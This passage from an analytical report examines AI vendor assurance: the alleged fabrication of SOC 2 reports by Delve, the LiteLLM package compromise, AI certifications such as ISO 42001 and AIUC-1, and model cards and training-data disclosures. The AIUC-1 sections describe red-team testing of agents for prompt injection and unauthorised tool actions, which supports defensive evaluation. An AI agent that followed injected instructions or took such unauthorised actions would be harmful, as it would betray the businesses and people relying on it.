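Within days of the accusation, one of Delve's customers, BerriAI, suffered a serious attack. BerriAI maintains LiteLLM, an open-source library that gives programs a common way to reach models from different developers. The company had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a site that has summarised the resulting lawsuits.

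In late March, attackers obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages. They posted two malicious versions that stole login credentials and API keys from the systems that installed them. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but thousands of systems downloaded them automatically.

Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including recorded interviews and passports. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports that Meta paused its work with the company. By 22 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the Wall Street Journal report *USA* (Bindley, 2026).

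In one of these suits, filed in Texas, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran named Mercor, Delve and BerriAI as defendants and alleged that Delve had fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. DeepDelver counted the same number of SOC 2 files, so the lawsuit is probably not independent confirmation. Accounts differ on how Delve was involved. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a complaint against Mercor and "its vendors" Delve and LiteLLM, whereas ComplianceHub.Wiki, citing TechCrunch, states that Mercor was not a Delve customer and was connected to Delve through LiteLLM.

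To prove that a false report hid the weak security that let the attackers in, someone would have to show that BerriAI's report was wrong about a control that mattered, that the attackers got in because that control was missing, and that Mercor relied on the report when it decided to use LiteLLM. Even conclusive proof that Delve wrote the auditor's conclusions would leave most of this unproven.

A sound SOC 2 report might not have covered the publishing account. If BerriAI's management had put only a hosted product in scope, an honest auditor could have examined the servers and staff access without looking at how the company released its free library. If releases had been in scope, the criteria on access and changes would have applied, and the auditor could have checked who held the publishing credentials, whether those credentials expired, and whether a second person had to approve each release.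 But those tests would have covered a period before the attack.

Mercor's own controls mattered too. A company that keeps to a fixed version of a library and waits a few days before installing a new one would have avoided a 40-minute attack, whatever BerriAI's auditor did. The plaintiff in another suit alleges that Mercor also lacked multi-factor authentication and encryption, which would be Mercor's failings rather than its suppliers'.

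A breach is weak evidence against a vendor's SOC 2 report. Suppose that one report in ten is worthless, and that companies with worthless reports suffer breaches twice as often as the rest. Before a breach, the odds that a report is worthless are 1 to 9. A breach doubles them to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%. A buyer should then ask more questions, but the report is still probably sound.

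BerriAI cut its ties with Delve after the attack and said it would seek new certification through Vanta, a competing platform. Most companies in its position would have left whether or not the certificates were good, so White and Beltran read too much into the move when they treat it as an implicit acknowledgement that the first certificates were inadequate.

A doubtful audit does not mean there were no controls. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), Scape, a Delve customer, told its own customers that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve. That may well be true, but if the audit was worthless, the buyer has only Scape's own statement as evidence.

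### Who checks the auditors

Only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue a SOC 2 opinion. In the United States, state boards issue the licences and can revoke them. The firm must also be independent of the company it examines, in fact and in appearance. According to DeepDelver's summary of the AICPA's standards, an auditor must not take on management's responsibilities or advocate for what it is examining, and must form its own conclusions.

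Compliance platforms make these rules harder to uphold. A platform may help a client set up its controls, introduce the auditor and supply the report template. The auditor can use evidence the platform has collected, but still has to decide what to test and judge the results. The profession regulates CPA firms, so its rules affect a platform mainly through the auditors who work with it.

The profession's main check on audit quality is peer review, in which an outside CPA inspects a sample of a firm's work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA changed its peer review guidance in May 2026 and warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. As the Delve files show, a templated report read alone can look as though the auditor wrote it for that client.

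Reviewers should now ask how a firm uses outside platforms and whether it finishes its audits implausibly fast. If they see warning signs, they may pull several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, led by different partners. They compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests. An audit that the firm did not adapt to the client's risks is "nonconforming", which means it materially breaches professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality procedures or have an outsider review its completed audits.

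The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work. Experts were already re-examining some peer reviewers' conclusions, and firms with SOC 2 practices will continue to get extra attention. The article does not mention Delve, and the AICPA's concern is older than the accusation. On 1 February, some weeks before DeepDelver's post, the journal had warned about promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports.

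Comparing five reports is a good way to find the kind of copying DeepDelver described, but it is slow because it happens only when a firm's review comes due. None of the follow-up actions in the article includes notifying buyers who already hold the firm's reports.

### Checks a buyer can make

A buyer with many suppliers can apply the AICPA's method by comparing reports from the same audit firm, of which it may already hold a dozen. Shared layouts and controls are normal, so the buyer can look instead for identical findings about events that should vary between companies, such as hires, incidents and lost customers. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, makes the same point about "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations. A buyer with only one report can search the web for an odd sentence to see whether it appears in other companies' documents.

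To check the auditor, the buyer can look up the firm with the state board that licensed it and confirm that the name on the cover, the signature and the licence number all belong to that firm. The buyer can ask for the firm's latest peer review report, and ask the vendor who introduced it to the auditor. The buyer can also contact the firm, using details from the licensing record rather than the report, to confirm that it issued this report for these dates.

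A report's dates can show that it was issued too quickly. ComplianceHub.Wiki suggests scrutinizing a vendor closely if it obtained SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a health-privacy certification together in under 60 days for less than $15,000. A low price alone proves little, because small companies have simple systems. But a Type II report covering three months cannot be genuine if it was ready 60 days after the vendor began operating its controls.

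To check the scope, the buyer should compare the categories named at the front of the report with the criteria tested at the back. DeepDelver found that the report for Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, was presented as covering all five categories, although the auditor had listed tests only for security. Anyone with the report could have noticed this without knowing anything about Delve. The system description should also name the product the buyer is paying for and describe it in terms that would not fit any other software company.

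The wording of the tests deserves the closest reading. Each result should address the control listed beside it, which the insurance result did not. Where the auditor could not test a control, the buyer can ask the vendor whether the stated reason is true. For example, a report that says no key staff changed that spring is wrong if the company advertised a new head of engineering in April.

The buyer can then pick two or three controls that matter to it and ask for the evidence behind them, such as the summary of the penetration test, the current risk assessment or the record of the last backup drill. DeepDelver's company had a clean SOC 2 report, a full trust page and a completed questionnaire, but it could not meet requests like these.

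## Certificates written for AI: ISO 42001, AIUC-1 and the proposed SOC 2 criteria

A SOC 2 report can pass every check a buyer runs and still not show how often the product gives wrong answers or follows an attacker's instructions. Several bodies now offer outside opinions meant to cover the AI itself. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or sending emails. The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria that mention AI, and the Cloud Security Alliance has a matrix of AI controls. These schemes differ considerably in whether the assessor looks at a management process, a control or what the model actually produces.

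| Scheme | What the assessor judges | Who judges it | Does an outsider test outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | An accredited certification body | Not as a requirement |
| AIUC-1 | One agent and the controls around it | AIUC, with an auditor it has accredited | Yes, every quarter |
| SOC 2 under the proposed criteria | Controls, including some over AI | An accounting firm | Not as a requirement |
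| Cloud Security Alliance matrix | Controls | The vendor, or an outside assessor | Not as a requirement |

### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for a management system

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation has an AI management system that meets the standard. Such a system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which the organisation decides how to build or use AI. Aprio (2026), an accounting firm accredited in April to issue these certificates, says they are open to organisations that develop, deploy or rely on AI. A buyer therefore can't tell from the logo alone whether a vendor trains its own models or uses another company's.

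As with other ISO management standards, the organisation chooses the scope and the certificate states it. The company selling the hospital chatbot could certify the team that builds its billing software and leave the chatbot out. A certificate covering the large AI developer's own work wouldn't extend to the chatbot either, because the software company wrote the system prompt and chose the filters. A buyer should read the scope statement and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation has adopted and the standard's suggested controls it left out.

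The auditor learns about a model mostly from records. The standard expects an organisation to assess how an AI system could affect people and to decide how it will check that the system works. For a chatbot, an auditor might ask for the test plan, the results and the name of whoever approved the release. The organisation sets the acceptable error rate. Suppose one vendor decides that 10% wrong answers is tolerable, measures 8% and releases the product. That vendor has followed its process. A second vendor sets a limit of 2%, measures 3% and releases anyway without recording why. The auditor would have reason to fault the second vendor, even though its chatbot gives far fewer wrong answers.

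The scheme's main strength is that an accreditation body checks the certifiers. Aprio needed approval from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which assesses a certifier's competence, consistency and impartiality against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021. This approval gives useful assurance about how the certifier works but none about how the model behaves.

### AIUC-1: testing the agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to insure, audit and certify AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser describes the standard as positioned to be a SOC 2 for AI agents.

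AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, gives a worked example. The risk is that an agent pays an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The vendor shows the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on the rate or value of its transactions, and the log of its tool calls. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its role. The settings and logs are evidence about the vendor's controls, much as in a SOC 2 audit, while the tests provide evidence about how the agent behaves.

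Other requirements concern what the vendor does once the agent is running. In the version of the framework that LatticeFlow reproduces, a vendor must monitor outputs continuously, have a system that flags high-risk outputs for a person to review, and appoint qualified outsiders to test for harmful outputs.

The Cloud Security Alliance says that AIUC begins certification by helping the vendor fix gaps in its policies and software. AIUC then tests the agent for invented facts, leaked data, harmful outputs, unsafe use of tools and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In the final stage, an auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited audit firms. Schellman (2026), the first authorised firm, says the technical tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios and that testing continues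 every quarter. AIUC, rather than the audit firm, issues the certificate.

Of the schemes compared here, AIUC-1 comes closest to what a buyer of a chatbot wants to know, but a pass still needs interpreting. Suppose an agent resists all 1,000 attack prompts in a test. If its true failure rate were 0.3% per prompt, the chance of a clean result would be

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

So the result is decent evidence that fewer than 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind succeed. But someone who sends 1,000 such prompts to an agent with a 0.3% failure rate has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and a real attacker will also try prompts unlike those in the test.

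Zeltser notes that documentation alone can satisfy some AIUC-1 controls in the safety and society sections, which call for judgement. He advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind those sections, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

The companies that hold the certificate interpret it differently. In August 2026 KPMG announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to have a certified AI capability. CFO Dive reported that the certificate covers a single agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG's staff by voice and writes up their expertise for use elsewhere in the firm. A KPMG executive called the certification "evidence of rigor" and said that it does not eliminate risk, an interpretation the testing can support. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, went beyond what the testing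 can support when it said its certification validates that its agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work.

### Reports that add AI to SOC 2

An accountant can examine a company against the SOC 2 criteria and another framework in the same engagement. The Cloud Security Alliance has long had such an arrangement for its older matrix of cloud-security controls, and the AICPA announced one for AI in October 2026. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the AICPA's magazine, *Journal of Accountancy*.

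A combined report could be an improvement for the hospital, because it would cover both who can read patients' messages and whether a malicious message can make the chatbot reveal someone else's. However, the two parts would rest on different kinds of evidence, and a reader might think the accountant did the testing that AIUC did. A buyer offered a pilot report should find out whether the accountant's opinion covers AIUC's test results or whether AIUC's certificate is only attached to the report. The same caution applies to any SOC 2 report that mentions AI, because management can add information at the back that the auditor's opinion does not cover. A table matching the company's controls to an AI framework may well be in that section.

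The Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls matrix is the list of controls behind the questionnaire that AI vendors fill in for its registry. It comes with instructions for auditors. Under the *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, an auditor checking legal compliance identifies which laws apply, reads the licences for training data and the contracts with the data's suppliers, confirms that the company has a process for following changes in the law, and then examines the safeguards that enforce its policies. These checks are useful to a buyer worried about copyright or personal data in a training set, which an ordinary SOC 2 report may not cover. They involve examining documents and controls, and an auditor could complete them without prompting the model.

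### What the proposed SOC 2 criteria would change

The AICPA released its exposure draft in October 2026. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide published by the compliance software company Secureframe, describes it in detail. Most of the draft is routine revision unrelated to AI. The AICPA would keep the five categories but cut the number of criteria from 61 to 50 by merging those that overlap. The security criteria would fall from 33 to 20. The draft would also drop references to a general framework for internal control, give almost every criterion a short title, and add criteria on testing recovery from disruption and on disposing of data.

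The draft addresses AI only in new points of focus, the optional guidance under each criterion. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists their subjects as AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and the risks of automated decisions. Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found AI language under 17 of the 50 criteria. Twelve of the 17 are security criteria, which every SOC 2 examination includes, so a vendor could not avoid the subject altogether by limiting the categories its report covers. But the points about AI in a system's inputs, processing and outputs fall under processing integrity, which would remain optional. OpenAI omits that category from its current report and could still omit it under the draft.

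The most useful change for buyers may be the new guidance on vendor management. It would cover third-party components, which the draft defines broadly enough to include AI models, APIs and plugins. An auditor would have clearer grounds to ask how the chatbot company chose its model and what it does when the model changes. The draft would also increase the number of change management criteria from one to three. These apply to all software, but a vendor that counts a new model version as a change would face more specific questions about who tested and approved it.

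None of this requires an auditor to test the model, and the draft says guidance on applying the criteria to AI is still in development. An auditor could confirm that a prompt injection filter was running, but the report would show how many attacks get past it only if the vendor had a control that measured this.

A second draft concerns how a company describes its system in the report. O'Bannon (2026) reported on it in November in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. This draft could matter as much to buyers as the first, because the description contains the commitments the auditor tests against.

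The AICPA is taking comments on the criteria until 15 January 2027 and may change them in response. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. A vendor whose twelve-month audit period starts in January 2028 would not receive its report until early 2029. Fitzgerald adds that accounting firms may interpret the start date differently when an audit period spans that date, so buyers will probably compare reports written against different criteria for a year or more.

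### The case for a shared certificate

Testing an agent properly is expensive, and most of the work would be the same for every customer. Suppose a thorough test costs $20,000 and a vendor has 300 customers. If each customer ran its own test, they would spend $6 million in total. In practice, the smaller ones would not test at all. One certificate could spare customers much of this expense. It would also make vendors easier to compare than questionnaires do, provided the vendors faced similar tests, and repeating the tests quarterly gives a record over time.

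The better argument may be that an AIUC-1 auditor routinely reads a supplier's production code and logs, which a hospital buying the product has little hope of doing. Some AI developers have gone further and let outside assessors work inside the company. Accountants also have a professional licence they can lose and must follow rules on independence, neither of which automatically applies to an AI testing start-up. Even Zeltser, who has serious doubts about how AIUC-1 is organised, tells buyers to treat a report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents.

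### The case against

The vendor still chooses what to certify. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products counts as one and which tools, data flows and settings to include. He warns that a report that refers vaguely to "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer uses. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment limited to the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled, and proposed a definition of an agent for regulators to adopt.

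There is also no agreed pass mark for behaviour. Payroll software either computes the right tax or doesn't, but nobody has settled how many prompt injections may succeed against a hospital chatbot, or how that limit should compare with the one for an agent that can move money. In AIUC's refund example, the report records the acceptance criteria alongside the findings, and the bank decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That is the right division of labour, but a buyer who looks only at the certificate skips the judgement about remaining risk that AIUC leaves to the buyer.

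In all of these schemes, the vendor selects and pays its auditor, and audit firms want repeat business. More unusually, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its insurance ties coverage to audit results, according to TechIntelPro's *AIUC Launches with $15M to Build AI Confidence Infrastructure* (2025). Zack Korman, as summarised by Zeltser, sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when rated companies paid the agencies and ratings became inflated.

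AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This is a fair answer, and neither a SOC 2 auditor nor an ISO certifier has quite the same incentive. But the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps rather than passing to other insurers, and on how many certified vendors buy a policy. It also applies only to harms that lead to a claim. The insurer loses no money if a patient gets bad advice from a chatbot about preparing for a procedure and never traces the problem to it.

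Changes to the product are the hardest problem to fix with a certificate. In its submission, AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new review, including a new model version, an edited system prompt, different data sources, new tools and wider permissions. A vendor that edits its prompt every week will run about 13 versions between quarterly tests. AIUC proposes reassessing only the parts that a change affects, which is sensible but relies on the vendor to notice and report the change. An annual ISO or SOC 2 audit can at best confirm that the vendor has a procedure for doing so.

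Much of this dispute is about incentives. Zeltser argues from the history of ratings and AIUC's founders from the logic of underwriting, but neither side shows how often certified agents have failed in use. The allegations against Delve make the worry about vendor-paid audits more concrete, but they are unproven and concern ordinary SOC 2 reports. Comparing incidents at certified and uncertified vendors would not settle the dispute, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. It would be better to test certified agents against new attacks, written by someone with no stake in the result, and compare the failure rates with those from AIUC's own tests. AIUC could also publish its quarterly test results and insurance claims, so that outsiders could see whether agents that did well in testing went on to cause fewer losses.

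## What model cards and dataset datasheets contain in practice

Most of what a buyer can read about a model's behaviour comes from its developer, usually in a model card if anyone can download the model. If the company selling the hospital chatbot had adapted such a model instead of renting one, it would probably send the hospital a card. Hugging Face displays the card on the front page of a model's repository, and developers can write as much or as little in it as they like.

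### What a card should contain

The original proposal by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections.

| Section | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version it is and under what licence |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment or conditions that might change the results |
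| Metrics | The measures of performance and any cut-off values |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same for the training data, as far as the developer can disclose it |
| Quantitative analyses | The results, broken down by the factors above |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as further tests a user should run |

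A developer can put text under every heading and still tell a buyer very little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that safety sections often rely on broad warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without describing what the developer tested, what went wrong or which conditions make failures more likely.

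The card for CTRL, a text generator from Salesforce, has more substance. According to *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), it describes how the developers tested the model for harmful output, reports on an audit and advises users to do further risk assessments. A buyer can ask for the results of that test, or decide that it covered the wrong harms. OpenAI's card for a version of Whisper, its speech-recognition model, names autonomous decision-making as an inappropriate use. A general warning about errors would probably not change a hospital's plan to let transcripts trigger treatment orders, but this specific warning would give the hospital reason to stop, or at least to ask OpenAI for an explanation.

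### What surveys of cards have found

Nearly every popular open-weight model now has a card, but many cards are short. Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, collected 926 English cards for popular models, and only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description, excluding code.

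Developers write more often about technical matters than about safety. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards for 11 topics and recorded whether each card covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% touched on safety evaluation, about 60% on bias, and about 20% on interpretability (why a model produces a particular output). Of the figures they give, only the one for interpretability is below half, although they describe safety topics as often appearing in fewer than half the cards. Many of the cards that raised safety or bias did so superficially, which is more worrying.

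Liang and colleagues had already found something similar in a much larger 2024 survey of 32,111 Hugging Face cards. As Chae and colleagues summarise the results, there were notable gaps in how developers described limitations and evaluation procedures. Naming a metric is easier than explaining a test, which may be why the smaller survey found metrics almost everywhere.

The cards are also hard to compare because developers label their sections differently. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in their sample, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A buyer who searches the cards for "limitations" may miss limitations described under other headings.

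Puhlfürß and colleagues drew 43 requirements from AI ethics guidelines and existing templates, then checked ten model cards against them. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and together they covered 13 of the requirements. The other five, for models that were trending on Hugging Face in early 2025, together covered 11. All ten gave some information about the quality of the model's data, training or results. None discussed trade-offs, such as giving up some accuracy for privacy, or explained how a user could understand why the model produced an output.

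Ten cards are a small sample, and the developers are not wholly to blame for the gaps. By the same count, the nine-section template covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, so a fully completed template would still miss more than half. Some requirements also apply more to a product than to a model, such as explaining how users learn that they are talking to an AI.

A model's popularity does not predict the quality of its card. Chae and colleagues counted words related to safety and governance in each card, and found that download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Counting words is a crude method, since a card that states "we did not test for bias" still counts as mentioning bias. Terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons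 appeared in 256 of the 500 cards, but it is unlikely that half of all popular cards discuss those risks seriously.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies rather than single cards. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities check what each company discloses about its main model against 100 indicators, from the sources of its training data to its policy on reporting misuse. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

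The average for all companies was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The recent fall looks like a collapse in openness, but part of it comes from changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones. They also scored four companies for the first time, and these got 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without the newcomers, the average would have been

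(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49

The newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point drop, but some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

Business customers may get better information than the public. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, computing and other resources. Perhaps their customers ask harder questions, but four companies are too few to be sure.

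One gap affects how buyers should read every accuracy figure. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Suppose a model saw 30% of the test questions during training and answers all of those correctly, but gets only 70% of new questions right. Its reported score would be

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

A buyer who expected 79% accuracy on its own questions would be disappointed.

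### What a completeness score can miss

Mamirov and colleagues also had language models score the public documentation of 50 models, and xAI scored close to 80%. In the index, it scored 14 out of 100. Both results could be fair, because the two projects measured different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, and xAI's documents concentrate on subjects such as refusals and resistance to attack. In the index, 34 of the 100 indicators concern the data, computing and other resources used to build a model, but Mamirov and colleagues gave those subjects only about 20% of the weight. A buyer who sees a transparency score therefore needs to find out which disclosures earned the points.

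Neither score depends on whether a company's statements are true. Suppose one vendor fills in all nine sections and reports 96% accuracy, but has accidentally tested the model on its training data. Another vendor writes three sentences saying that it tested the model on 400 questions from one hospital, that 48 answers were wrong, and that it tested only in English. The first vendor would get the higher completeness score, although the hospital would learn more from the second. A low score is often more useful than a high one, because the buyer can use it to see which questions to ask.

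Cards drafted by language models show that a card can be complete without being fully accurate. Toma and colleagues built a tool that writes a card from a model's files and any research paper about the model. They compared its drafts for 48 models with the original cards. The drafts scored about 0.9 on average for similarity in meaning, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 54% were entirely correct. Most of the others had minor errors, typically in one section, where the tool had speculated or cited a source that did not support the text.

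The conditions were favourable because the researchers had picked popular models with long, detailed cards. The drafts resembled the originals least in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, which are among the most important to a buyer. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still could not provide real results for tests that had not been run.

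Language models seem better at reorganising what developers have already written. Toma and colleagues had a model sort the same 48 cards into a standard template and write "Not available" wherever information was missing. In the median case it lost 4.5% of the information, and it misplaced text in only 1.9% of sections. A buyer comparing many vendors could use the same method to list the gaps in each vendor's documentation, as long as someone checked the output against the originals.

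### Models built on other models

Many vendors fine-tune somebody else's model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the chatbot company fine-tuned an open-weight model on 20,000 conversations about hospital bills. Its model card might describe those conversations carefully but omit the far larger body of text used to train the original model. The original developer's card may not describe that text either, which would leave most of the model's training data undocumented.

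According to Toma and colleagues, cards for adapted models often extend the original model's card. This is convenient for readers, but the copied test results describe the model before it was adapted. For example, fine-tuning on billing conversations could make the model less likely to refuse dangerous medical requests, and the copied refusal rate would not reflect that.

A model can also learn from another model's outputs without containing any of its weights. Chae and colleagues call the result "hidden heritage", because a company using the model cannot tell whether, for example, its way of refusing requests came from an undisclosed model. They propose a safety card that lists earlier models, machine-generated training data and AI feedback, and that gives this history priority over benchmark scores. That order seems wrong for most buyers, because testing the finished model gives better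 evidence of how it behaves than knowing its history does. The history is still useful for deciding which other cards to read and which known faults to test for.

Restrictions on use can get lost in the same way. Only 106 of the 500 cards mentioned an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has published one for Qwen, but the Qwen cards and licences do not mention it, so a company that builds on a Qwen model may not know the policy exists.

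### What developers disclose about training data

The datasheet that Gebru and colleagues designed covers a dataset's whole life, including how its creators cleaned it, how they distribute it and who will correct errors. This is manageable for a set of 50,000 labelled photographs, but developers rarely publish anything so thorough for a commercial language model trained on much of the public web.

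Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The law applies to systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. Under California Civil Code section 3111, the summary must cover 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, the period of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or machine-generated text. The law exempts a few systems, such as those used only for security or for flying aircraft.

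The requirement also extends to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune an existing model, as the lawyers Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) note in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*. A chatbot vendor that fine-tuned its model might therefore owe the public its own summary, which a buyer could ask to see.

The law does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems. OpenAI gave fuller answers in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form it completed under European Union rules.

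| Subject | California page, all systems | EU form, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners' data, and data from users and human trainers | Names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes the rest by type |
| Size | Trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) across all media | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
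| Collection period | From about 2018 | Crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Machine-generated data | Used | Used; from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed models, some of them third parties' |

OpenAI's European and Californian disclosures give different start dates for data collection. The European date is 2013, before OpenAI existed, so it probably includes pages that somebody else archived, while the Californian date is probably when OpenAI began its own collecting. The California law's question covers data collected by anyone, so the earlier date looks like the better answer. Even in the longer form, OpenAI answered the question about the most relevant website domains by listing kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, without naming any.

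Anthropic's California disclosure is longer, but *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, by Tyler Johnston, argues that it is vague and that a language model wrote all of it. The evidence on authorship is indirect, since it comes from an AI-text detector and from formatting typical of Claude. Johnston also asked Claude to write a deliberately vague disclosure for an imaginary AI company, and it produced phrases nearly identical to some of Anthropic's. Readers probably can't learn much about a company from a statement that a model could write without seeing the company's records.

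Johnston also noticed that Anthropic put its training data at "billions of tokens", which looks like a plain error because Meta had used 15 trillion for a model it released in 2024. He still thought the document might be better than those of Anthropic's peers.

A company can also answer every item without giving much information. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, went through the law's list in order in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). To explain how its datasets served the purpose of its system, it wrote that they further its mission to unite emotional intelligence with "raw intelligence". The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many developers to model their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so short answers may become the norm.

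### Why developers disclose so little

Developers mainly argue that disclosure would help their competitors, because they spend heavily on choosing and cleaning data and a rival could copy a detailed description of that work. xAI sued California on these grounds in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013, the state's AI data disclosure law, takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

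California replies that the disclosures help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Supporters of the law, including the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), add that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. That is true of the short summaries companies have posted so far, but it doesn't show that detailed ones would be harmless.

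Some evidence suggests that developers could disclose more. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five early summaries written for the European rules, and four passed, including those of small open-source teams. Small teams can evidently produce these summaries, though they have less to lose to rivals than OpenAI does. The leading developers had published none when the review appeared in March. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before European regulators could begin enforcing the requirement, so the prospect of enforcement may have mattered more than the difficulty of the work.

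Fear of lawsuits is probably as strong a motive as competition for withholding training data sources. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and a developer that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, thinks such lawsuits have encouraged secrecy. In December 2025, a lawyer for OpenAI urged California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). This secrecy should not reassure a buyer, who may want to know about the legal risk before depending on the model.

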